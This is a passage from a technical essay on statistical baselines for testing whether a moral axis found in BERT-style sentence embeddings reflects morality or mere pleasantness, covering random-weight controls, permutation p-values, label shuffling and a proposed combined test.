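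I read these results as evidence that sentence training exposed moral information already in the English and Chinese vectors, and reinforced it by an unknown amount. The question remains open for other languages. A classifier could settle much of this if it were trained on the vectors from before sentence training, using human ratings of some verbs, and tested on others. Good predictions would mean that the information was already there but in lower components. One could also repeat the sentence training without the contradictions that set something good against something bad. If the correlation stayed near 0.85, those contradictions could not have been its main source.

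The same comparison is possible with any newer encoder whose underlying language model is available. For gte-Qwen2, one could run the analysis on Qwen2 before and after the training that turned it into an encoder, and also record the variance shares that Hämmerl and colleagues left out.

### Individual words and negation

The axis still depends heavily on single words after sentence training. Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in English, German and Czech, filtered out bad translations, and read the 500 sentence pairs whose scores differed most for each combination of models. These are some of the English scores.

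| Subtitle | English BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| You poisoned us. | −0.82 | −0.63 |
| Pure poison. | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| Traitors like you! | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| They're dying to meet you. | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| You kissed him. | 0.21 | −0.36 |

"Pure poison" names a substance, but it scores about as badly as poisoning people. *Poison* is one of the seed verbs, and it seems to lower the score about as much whether or not the phrase describes an act of poisoning. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that "Traitors like you!" scores well because "like you" can also express affection. But English BERT handled the idiom in "dying to meet you", so it isn't simply adding up the words.

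XLM-R made stranger mistakes in other languages. It gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", a score of 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. A resemblance to English doesn't explain why "I'll strangle you!" scored 0.90 in German, or why the Czech word for a crowbar made any sentence very positive. Because the researchers looked only at the largest disagreements, these examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

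They also applied the axis to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to the five concerns of moral foundations theory. To do this, they reduced questions about whether "someone suffered emotionally" to plain statements, and reversed the scores of those that a person who cared about the issue should disapprove of. They removed *not* and *never* from two statements because language models handle negation badly. They also rewrote other statements that still came out with the wrong sign. For example, "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal" became a statement about one of the *best* things, with its score reversed.

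Even then, no model matched the average human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China, or even the order in which people rank the five concerns. The differences between languages didn't follow cultural differences either. This is weaker evidence against a moral axis than it seems, because the questionnaire measures how far people agree with a statement, and an axis could score the conduct in a statement perfectly without measuring agreement. For example, a perfect axis would presumably give hurting animals a low score whether the statement was that it is the best thing to do or the worst.

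Two control questions, which the questionnaire includes to catch inattentive people, are easier to interpret. "Someone was good at math" should be morally neutral, and it scored near zero in English, Chinese and Czech. In German it scored moderately high, perhaps because the translation uses a word for achievements. "It is better to do good than to do bad" should score near the top, but its scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. The sentence contains both *good* and *bad*, and the embeddings apparently did not capture which one is described as better.

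As a check, Hämmerl and colleagues ran the questionnaire on XLM-R without sentence training and got inconsistent scores that were quite unlike human ones. They conclude that their main results are not arbitrary. That seems fair, but the main results didn't match human scores either, so the check mostly confirms that sentence training changes the scores.

### Networks that have learned nothing

XLM-R without sentence training had still learned from an enormous amount of text, so a stricter control would use a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmon of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers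 had run a very large number of tests without correcting for false positives.

The paper repeats the experiment with a BERT whose weights are random. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the word vectors in each layer, and correlates the principal components with whether the review was favourable. Several components pass the usual threshold for significance. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11, or 1.3 per cent of the variation, is enough to pass, and one test in twenty should do so by chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove these results.

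The MoralDirection avoids this problem because it uses one component, chosen before anyone looked at the ratings, and its correlation with them is far too strong to be chance. The paper's more serious cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give. A significance test against zero correlation can't distinguish these effects from those of a random network.

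Sentence embeddings from a network with random weights still carry information, because each word has its own vector and sentences that share words get similar embeddings. A classifier trained on labelled reviews can learn that the vector for *awful* goes with bad ones. Such a classifier does better than guessing on embeddings from the paper's random BERT. Heap and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found something similar with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a limited number of features. Many of the features looked meaningful even though the network's weights were random.

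PCA uses no labels, so it should be less prone to this error. In a random network, the vectors for the 64 verbs should look much like noise, with a first component that explains little of the variance and hardly correlates with the ratings. Spelling could be an exception, because BERT splits rare words into pieces, and words that share a piece will have similar vectors. Eight of the 24 unpleasant seed verbs, such as *misreport* and *victimise*, begin with *mis-* or end in *-ise* or *-ize*, but none of the 24 pleasant ones does. A random encoder might therefore separate some unpleasant verbs from the rest without any information about their meaning.

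There are several ways to remove learning from an encoder, and each answers a different question.

| Encoder | What a strong correlation with the ratings would show |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Spelling, length or the procedure itself can produce the agreement |
| Learned word vectors, all later layers random | Vocabulary is enough |
| Learned from text, no sentence training | Labelled sentence pairs are unnecessary |
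| Random weights, then sentence training | Labelled sentence pairs are enough |

Only the third control has published results for the MoralDirection, in Hämmerl and colleagues' study. The fourth would be the most direct test of whether the axis comes from contradictions. Any of these controls should use at least 20 random networks, the minimum the paper gives for reaching the usual significance threshold.

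*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying a random rotation to a network's vectors. That would be useless here, because PCA would return the same variance shares and the same scores, whatever they represent. If R is the rotation, the covariance matrix S becomes RSRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, and the first component w becomes Rw. The score of a phrase x is then (Rx)·(Rw) = x·w.

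Comparing the real encoder with a network whose weights are all random is about as easy a test to pass as comparing it with pure noise. If the real encoder does much better, the axis depends on something learned, but an axis that measured only pleasantness would pass just as easily. A failure would be far more informative, because it would point to a fault in the verbs or the procedure.

Keeping the learned word vectors makes the test more demanding. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, passed such vectors through networks with random weights and trained classifiers on the output. These classifiers performed surprisingly close to those that used fully trained sentence encoders. The MoralDirection might also survive this change, at least for single verbs. That would mean that the later layers, which combine the words' meanings, are not needed to put *smile* and *murder* at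 opposite ends. Those layers should matter most for phrases like "kill time", where the verb alone is misleading. Even if the direction survived, it would not be an artefact, because the word vectors are learned from text.

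## Permutation and resampling baselines for a moral axis

Three random sets of verbs are too few to show how unusual the MoralDirection is. The verbs that Schramowski and colleagues chose gave a larger first component than any of the three sets, and that component predicted human ratings better. But a fourth random set would also have ranked first a quarter of the time. Rerunning the analysis hundreds of times would give a more precise comparison, though its meaning would depend on what changes between runs. Some plausible procedures always give the same result, regardless of what the encoder has learned.

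### The p-value and its floor

All these baselines can use the same p-value. Compute a statistic on the real data, such as the first component's share of the variance. Then compute it on B data sets produced under the null hypothesis, and count the number b that are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution as the B null results, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The chance that at most b null results equal or exceed it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three random sets and 0.001 with 999.

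Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complain that genetics papers and software often use b/B instead. This produces too many false positives, even though b/B looks like the natural estimate. With 20 null results and a threshold of 0.05, a result passes when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5 per cent. The estimate can also be exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. In one of their examples, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even though none has any effect.

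*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1s is exact if all the shuffles differ from one another and from the original arrangement. Repeats make it slightly conservative, but they are not a concern here because 48 verbs can be split into two groups of 24 in about 32 trillion ways.

A recent study of moral judgment reports a p-value that its own null results contradict. Shi found separate directions for the type of moral question and for acceptability, and tested whether the order of adding them to a model's activations matters. The two orders differed by 0.719 on average, compared with a mean of 0.915 (standard deviation 0.134) for 100 pairs of random directions. The appendix places 0.719 at the 8th percentile of the random pairs but reports p < 0.0001.

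If eight random pairs came out at or below 0.719, p is 9/101, or about 0.09. Similarly, 0.719 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The paper also gives a t-value of −4.20 without showing how it was calculated. It may come from comparing the 30 test questions with the mean of the random pairs, but by that method many of the random pairs would also count as significantly different from that mean. This test therefore gives much weaker support than the paper suggests for the claim that the two directions work independently.

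Shi also tested adding two random directions, and their effects were less than half as large as that of the question-type direction. The gap is encouraging, but with only two random directions, a rank-based p-value can't be lower than one third.

### Shuffling coordinates

Horn (1965) introduced parallel analysis, the standard test for the size of a component, in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the original method, which simulates data with the same variances as the real data but without the correlations. Horn kept a component if its eigenvalue exceeded the average from the simulations, while a stricter version requires it to exceed 95 per cent of the simulated values. Buja and Eyuboglu (1992) examined the method as a form of permutation test in *Remarks on Parallel Analysis*. Dobriban (2017) describes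 their version in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, and for verbs it would work as follows.

1. Arrange the embeddings in a table with one row per verb and one column per coordinate.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that *murder* might get its first coordinate from *hug* and its second from *travel*.
3. Run PCA on the shuffled table and record the first component's share of the variance.
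4. Repeat many times, and compare the real share with the shuffled ones.

The null hypothesis is that the coordinates are unrelated. Rejecting it shows only that some of them are correlated, as they are in almost any trained encoder. If all the columns had equal variance, the first component's share of the variance after shuffling would be close to the 2.5 per cent of pure noise, far below the 14 or 15 per cent from random verbs. The third random set, whose first component has nothing to do with approval, would probably pass the test as easily as the moral verbs.

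Dobriban proved that the permutation method reliably finds large components if there are many coordinates and each component is spread over more than a few of them. With 64 verbs, 1,024 coordinates are enough, but the components may not be spread widely enough, because BERT has rogue coordinates that vary far more than the rest. Shuffling a coordinate's values across verbs doesn't change its variance. If the first component were essentially one rogue coordinate, the shuffled data would therefore have nearly the same component, and the test would not reject the null hypothesis.

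Because parallel analysis shuffles each column separately, its result depends on the choice of coordinates, although PCA itself does not. Suppose an invented encoder has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1. The first component has 80 per cent of the variance, and shuffling the columns makes little difference, so parallel analysis does not retain it. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees gives each coordinate a variance of 2.5 and the pair a covariance of 1.5, and the first component still has 80 per cent. But shuffling now removes the covariance and lowers the share to about 50 per cent, so parallel analysis retains the same component. It's hard to say why correlation between an encoder's coordinates should matter, since they usually have no individual meaning, unlike the columns of a questionnaire, each of which is a question that somebody chose to ask.

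A single unusual verb can also make a permutation test misleading. Suppose 64 verb vectors have nothing in common, but one is about three times as long as the others. That verb alone accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance, and the first component points towards it. Shuffling the values within each column scatters the verb's large numbers across all the rows, so the first component's share of the variance drops to a few per cent. The unshuffled share then looks like evidence of a general pattern, though it comes from one verb.

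Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, handle this kind of uneven noise by flipping the sign of each number in the table with probability one half instead of moving it. The outlying verb's vector keeps its length in the null data and produces a first component of about the same size there, so the test no longer counts it as structure. This version also has a weak null hypothesis, which almost any meaning shared between verbs would be enough to reject.

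### Shuffling moral labels

PCA doesn't use the labels "right" and "wrong", so shuffling them doesn't change the share of variance a component explains. Every shuffled data set gives the same value as the real one, so the p-value is 1 for any encoder and any list of verbs. Label shuffling can only test statistics that use the labels, such as the correlation between the first component and human ratings. The null hypothesis for that correlation is that axis scores and ratings are unrelated. Rejecting it shows that the axis predicts approval, but an axis of pleasantness would too.

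A permutation test should shuffle the labels by verb rather than by question. The 64 seed verbs in ten templates make 640 questions, but the ten questions about a verb such as "murder" are far from independent. If an axis is unrelated to the labels, its correlation with them has a standard deviation of about 0.13 with 64 independent verbs and 0.04 with 640 independent questions. A correlation of 0.2 would therefore be five standard deviations from zero under shuffling by question, but only 1.6 under shuffling by verb.

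The human ratings need similar care, because the 117 phrases use only about 24 verbs. The simplest approach is to average the ratings of phrases that share a verb and shuffle the averages. One could also shuffle the ratings only among phrases with the same verb, so that "kill time" and "kill people" might swap ratings. That would test whether the axis reflects anything beyond the verb.

Shuffling gives an exact test of independence but not of zero correlation, as Romano (2015) points out. Suppose half the phrases are bland and score 0 on both the axis and approval, while the other half score 1 or −1 on each, at random. The two scores are uncorrelated but not independent, because they are non-zero for the same phrases. The correlation's standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large across samples as across shuffles, so a test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject zero correlation about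 17 per cent of the time. To correct this, Romano divides the correlation by an estimate of its standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle.

Ordinary shuffling is also the wrong null for separating morality from pleasantness, because it breaks the link between moral and pleasantness ratings as well. For a partial correlation, one would instead predict the moral ratings from pleasantness, shuffle the prediction errors, and add them back to the predicted values. The resulting ratings depend on pleasantness about as much as the real ones do, and have no other link to the axis.

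*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) is a good example of what label shuffling can establish. Zhao wrote 636 short sentences and scored each from −5 for despair and self-blame to 5 for compassion and peace. Simple regressions on the vectors from five models explained 63 to 79 per cent of the variation in the scores of new sentences. None of 200 shuffles of the scores produced a result close to the real one, so the p-value was 1/201, or 0.00498, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. A second test, with seven ordered categories in place of scores, gave the same p-value for every model. After the usual correction for ten tests, each p-value is 0.0498, just below the 0.05 threshold.

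For one of the five models, Zhao chose a layer that had done well in a preliminary comparison of layers, and the procedure as described doesn't repeat this choice in each shuffle. This makes the p-value too small in principle, but the real result is so far from the shuffled ones that the error can hardly matter. A greater problem is that the scores may not capture more than pleasantness, as Zhao intended them to. Despair and peace differ in pleasantness, and the study has no separate pleasantness ratings. More shuffles wouldn't fix a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes from errors of estimation, such as a missing correction for multiple tests.

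### Flipping the sign of differences

If a study uses matched pairs, such as *compliment* and *slander*, it can run PCA on the differences between their vectors. A tempting baseline is to reverse a random half of the differences, as if someone had mixed up which act was better. Without centring, this changes nothing. PCA then depends on the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all the differences dᵢ, and

(−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ.

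Every flipped data set has the same components and variance shares as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. Centring each pair on its own midpoint, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, gives the same result because a flip only swaps the pair's two opposite vectors. A useful control has to change which words form a pair.

Centring all the differences together makes the flips matter, but if every difference is the better act minus the worse one, it also subtracts whatever the better acts have in common, which is the mean difference. In an invented example with approval as the first coordinate, the four differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their mean is (3, 0). Centring leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes approval, so the first component is the second coordinate and has all the variance.

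Reversing the first two differences makes the mean (0, 0), so centring removes nothing. The first component is now approval, with 90 per cent of the variance. The null data therefore contain the moral axis that centring removed from the real data. On a longer list with this pattern, the first component's share of 100 per cent in the real data would exceed its share in nearly every flipped version, and a researcher could report a highly significant component that has nothing to do with approval.

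Centring was the right choice in Farquhar and colleagues' study of film reviews, where the mean difference was only the general effect of changing the label.

Sign flips do work with a statistic that depends on the signs. One is the length of the mean difference. If n differences each have length 1 and an average cosine of c with one another, the squared length of their mean is

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

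If 24 pairs have nothing in common, the mean of their unit-length difference vectors has a length of about 0.20. An average cosine of 0.2 between those vectors raises it to 0.48. Flipping their signs at random gives lengths near 0.20, so an observed value of 0.48 would be well above chance. Rejecting this null hypothesis shows that the better acts differ from the worse ones in a consistent way, though possibly only in pleasantness.

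Random flips also work for methods that learn from labels. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. They used people's choices between two answers to fit a direction that predicts the preferences of a whole population. They then reversed each choice with probability one half and fitted the direction again. In both data sets, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original and predicted choices no better than guessing.

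### Random directions

Comparing the first component's share of variance with those of random directions has the opposite fault, because by definition no direction has more variance than the first component. Its share would exceed those of 999 random directions even if the embeddings were pure noise, so the p-value would always be 0.001.

A direction fitted to labels is not guaranteed to account for more variance than random directions, but this test is very easy to pass. The direction that Zhao fitted to the sentence scores accounted for between 1.6 and 4.8 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and beat all 500 random directions in each. The random directions averaged between 0.049 and 0.259 per cent. These averages depend almost entirely on the number of dimensions, because a random direction in d dimensions accounts for exactly 1/d of the variance on average. The models at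 the two extremes have 2,048 and 384 dimensions, which gives 0.049 and 0.260 per cent.

Zhao also used directions fitted to shuffled scores, which are a better baseline. These had more variance than random directions, but substantially less than the real one. For one encoder, a regression could explain 79 per cent of the variation in the scores before the real direction was removed from the embeddings, and 50 per cent afterwards. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores left the figure at 79 per cent. This is good evidence that much of the information about the scores lies along one direction.

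Random directions are also a lenient baseline for cosines. Eldagla and colleagues compared their population direction with directions for eleven concepts, such as helpfulness and confidence, and with 10,000 random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random cosine has a standard deviation of 1/64, so an absolute cosine above about 0.03 counts as significant. Seven concepts passed, with absolute cosines between 0.035 and 0.077. The concept with the largest cosine accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the direction's squared length. A "significant" alignment between the MoralDirection and human kindness could have an equally small cosine.

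Two axes can have a cosine near zero and still produce correlated scores. On one data set, the population direction had a cosine of only 0.01 with the original reward model's scoring direction, yet their scores correlated at 0.63. This can happen because embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. A comparison of axes should therefore include both the cosine between them and the correlation between their scores.

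### Redrawing the verbs

Schramowski and colleagues tested whether the choice of verbs matters by comparing their chosen list with three random sets. The random sets contained only common verbs, whereas the chosen list also includes rare ones like *illegalize*, so some of the difference in variance share may come from the chosen list's wider range of frequencies. A fuller test would match the sets for verb frequency.

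1. Collect several thousand verbs, and group them by frequency and by the number of pieces into which the encoder splits them.
2. Replace each of the 64 seed verbs with a random verb from its own group.
3. Put the new verbs into the same ten templates and compute the first component.
4. Record its share of the variance and the absolute value of its correlation with a fixed set of human ratings.
5. Repeat 999 times, and find the rank of the original list on each measure.

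The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

The null hypothesis is that the chosen verbs behave like any others of the same frequency. Rejecting it shows that the choice of verbs made a difference, which is expected under both the selection and the valence readings. The distribution of the 999 correlations would probably be more informative than the p-value. Two of the three random sets had correlations of 0.60 or more, but with only three draws, the true proportion could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. If it were near 99 per cent, this axis would be the ordinary main direction of English verbs in these questions, whereas a proportion near 9 per cent would suggest that the two random sets reached 0.60 by chance.

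The test would be much more demanding if the replacement verbs also matched the originals in pleasantness. For example, *bask* might replace *hug*, and *ache* might replace *slander*. The new list would then match the original in pleasantness but describe almost no conduct. If the original verbs still predicted moral ratings better than nearly all such lists, general pleasantness would be a poor explanation for their success.

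Drawing more than three sets is inexpensive, because the encoder needs to process each verb only once per template and every later draw reuses the same vectors. With ten templates, a pool of 5,000 verbs requires 50,000 short questions. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 running about 113,000 texts through a language model more than twenty times the size of BERT-large.

### Matched contrasts on many attributes

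A random set of verbs, unlike the moral set, doesn't contain two opposed groups, so it can't show whether a non-moral opposition would have done as well. Adding one matched contrast, such as cooking against office work, would help, but the result might depend on which contrast the researcher chose. Using a large collection of contrasts would make the comparison a proper test, provided that each goes through the same selection as the moral verbs.

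1. Draw two words at random from the vocabulary and collect the nearest neighbours of each, which gives two word lists.
2. Rank about 20,000 verbs by their average similarity to one list minus their average similarity to the other. This is how the group originally found its Dos and Don'ts.
3. Take 24 verbs from the top fifty, 24 from the bottom fifty and 16 from the middle.
4. Have people rate the verbs, and discard the contrast if one end is clearly more pleasant than the other.
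5. Put the verbs into the ten templates, compute the first component, and record the same measures as before.

The null hypothesis is that the encoder represents the moral contrast no more strongly than an arbitrary contrast selected in the same way. Choosing from the extremes raises the variance share of every contrast, so it no longer favours the moral one. If six of 99 arbitrary contrasts matched or exceeded the MoralDirection's share of 25.64 per cent, p would be 7/100 and that share would be unremarkable. If none did, the encoder would distinguish good from bad unusually strongly.

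This is the most informative baseline for the variance share, but even a very low p-value wouldn't show whether the axis reflects morality or pleasantness, because the baseline excludes contrasts in pleasantness. Testing that requires a separate, direct comparison with a seed set that contrasts pleasant and unpleasant verbs that imply no moral judgement of conduct.

The p-value also assumes that the contrasts are independent. Eldagla and colleagues found that their eleven concepts amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions, using a measure of how evenly the concepts spread over the space. *Safety* and *values* had a cosine of 0.98. If 99 contrasts overlapped so much that they were equivalent to only 19 independent ones, a p-value of 0.01 would be closer to 0.05. Drawing the words at random should reduce the overlap, and one can measure what remains.

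Word lists written by a language model would add another source of error. Eldagla and colleagues had two models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts from identical instructions. The directions from the two models' texts had an average cosine of 0.67, and for *repetition* the cosine was negative. Sampling noise was too small to explain this, since directions from two halves of one model's texts had a cosine of about 0.95. A moral axis and a prudential axis could therefore easily differ because different models wrote their word lists. Using at least two lists per attribute, from different sources, would reveal this.

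### Searching through layers and components

Many studies don't choose one component in advance. BERT-large has 24 layers, and ten components from each would give 240 chances to find a high correlation. If all 240 were independent and unrelated to morality, the best would typically correlate with the ratings at about 0.37 for 64 verbs and 0.58 for 24 verbs. The second figure is almost as high as the correlations from the two successful random sets, which each came from a single component.

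A maximum statistic is a convenient way to correct for such a search.

1. Record the largest absolute correlation over all the layers and components.
2. Shuffle the ratings once, and use the same shuffled ratings for every layer and component.
3. Record the largest absolute correlation again.
4. Repeat 999 times, and apply the formula to these maxima.

Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so 240 components amount to far fewer independent tests, and dividing the significance threshold by 240 would be too strict. Taking the maximum across components in each shuffle accounts for this overlap, because the shuffled ratings are compared with the same components. Any other choice based on the ratings, such as which template is best, also has to be repeated in each shuffle.

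Alternatively, one can make these choices on one set of phrases and test the result on another. Shi did something like this by choosing the layer on a separate validation set. For the MoralDirection, the test phrases should use verbs that appear in none of the seed sets. Otherwise, the overlap gives the chosen list an unfair advantage.

### How far the axis moves

Resampling can also show how precisely a list of verbs determines the axis. In a bootstrap, one draws 24 pleasant, 24 unpleasant and 16 other verbs from the original groups, allowing repeats, and measures the angle between the new first component and the old one, using the absolute value of the cosine. The angles are a rough guide because each bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the original verbs, some of them several times.

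A simpler check is to split the verb list in half and compare the axes from the two halves. If the MoralDirection were as accurate as the spiked model suggests, two halves of 32 verbs would give axes about 25 degrees apart through sampling error alone. A much larger angle would mean that the halves have different true axes, or that a second component of similar size is interfering.

Eldagla and colleagues ran such a check with two separate halves of their participants. Scores from the two resulting directions correlated at 0.92, and each direction predicted people's choices about equally well, even though the cosine between the directions was only 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. Two lists of verbs could likewise give rather different directions and nearly the same moral ranking. The agreement between scores matters more for a claim about predicting approval, but the angle would be a serious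 problem for a claim about where the encoder represents morality.

A permutation test can check whether a moral axis and a pleasantness axis differ. It pools the 24 right verbs with the 24 pleasant ones, splits them at random into two new groups of 24, and does the same for the other groups. It then recomputes both first components and the angle between them, and repeats this many times. The null hypothesis is that both seed sets are samples from one population of good, bad and neutral verbs. If the real angle is larger than nearly all the angles from the shuffled sets, the two axes differ by more than sampling error.

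### A complete test for 24, 24 and 16 verbs

The following design would combine these pieces for one encoder. The researcher should fix every choice, including the use of only the first component, before computing any axis.

1. Write 200 test phrases as plain statements, each with a different main verb. Include acts that are right but unpleasant, acts that are wrong but pleasant, and cases of good and bad luck. Have people rate each phrase for morality and, separately, for pleasantness.
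2. Choose a moral seed set of 24 right, 24 wrong and 16 neutral verbs, using ratings from other people and none of the verbs in the test phrases.
3. Choose a pleasantness set of the same size from verbs for things that happen to people, such as *flourish* and *ache*, with the same spread of pleasantness as the moral set.
4. Produce 99 matched contrasts and 999 frequency-matched random sets.
5. Embed all the verbs in the ten original questions and average over the questions. Then centre each set and compute its first component.
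6. Compare the moral set's variance share with those of the 99 contrasts, and its absolute correlation with moral ratings with those of the 999 random sets.
7. Compute the partial correlation with moral ratings, controlling for pleasantness, and compare it with 999 shuffles of the prediction errors.
8. Compare the angle between the moral and pleasantness axes with the angles after 999 exchanges of verbs.

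Two hundred phrases would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2, if the phrases are independent and the pleasantness ratings are accurate. The four readings predict different patterns.

| Reading | Share, against 99 contrasts | Correlation, against 999 random sets | Correlation after controlling for pleasantness | Angle between moral and pleasantness axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
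| Moral structure | Probably among the largest | Among the largest | Clearly above the shuffles | Larger than after exchanging verbs |
| Valence | Among the largest, but similar for the pleasantness set | Among the largest, but similar for the pleasantness set | No higher than the shuffles | No larger than after exchanging verbs |
| Selection | In the middle | Among the largest | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
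| Property of embeddings | In the middle, and similar for random sets | In the middle | No firm prediction, but similar for every set | Small, as between any two sets |

A claim that the axis is specific to morality should require low p-values in all of the last three columns. Because every test has to succeed, the p-values need no correction for multiple tests. If a low p-value in any one of the four columns were enough, the chance of a false positive could be as high as 20 per cent. The requirement leaves out the variance share because an encoder could represent morality distinctly without representing it more strongly than other attributes.

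The moral and valence readings could both be partly right. For instance, if the partial correlation were about 0.2 and the angle only slightly larger than after exchanging verbs, the axis would mainly reflect pleasantness, with some moral content.

Finally, the researcher should repeat steps 5 to 8 with plain statements, such as "Yesterday I had to ...", instead of the ten questions. If the partial correlation is well above the values from the shuffles with the questions but not with the statements, the moral part of the axis depends on asking about approval.
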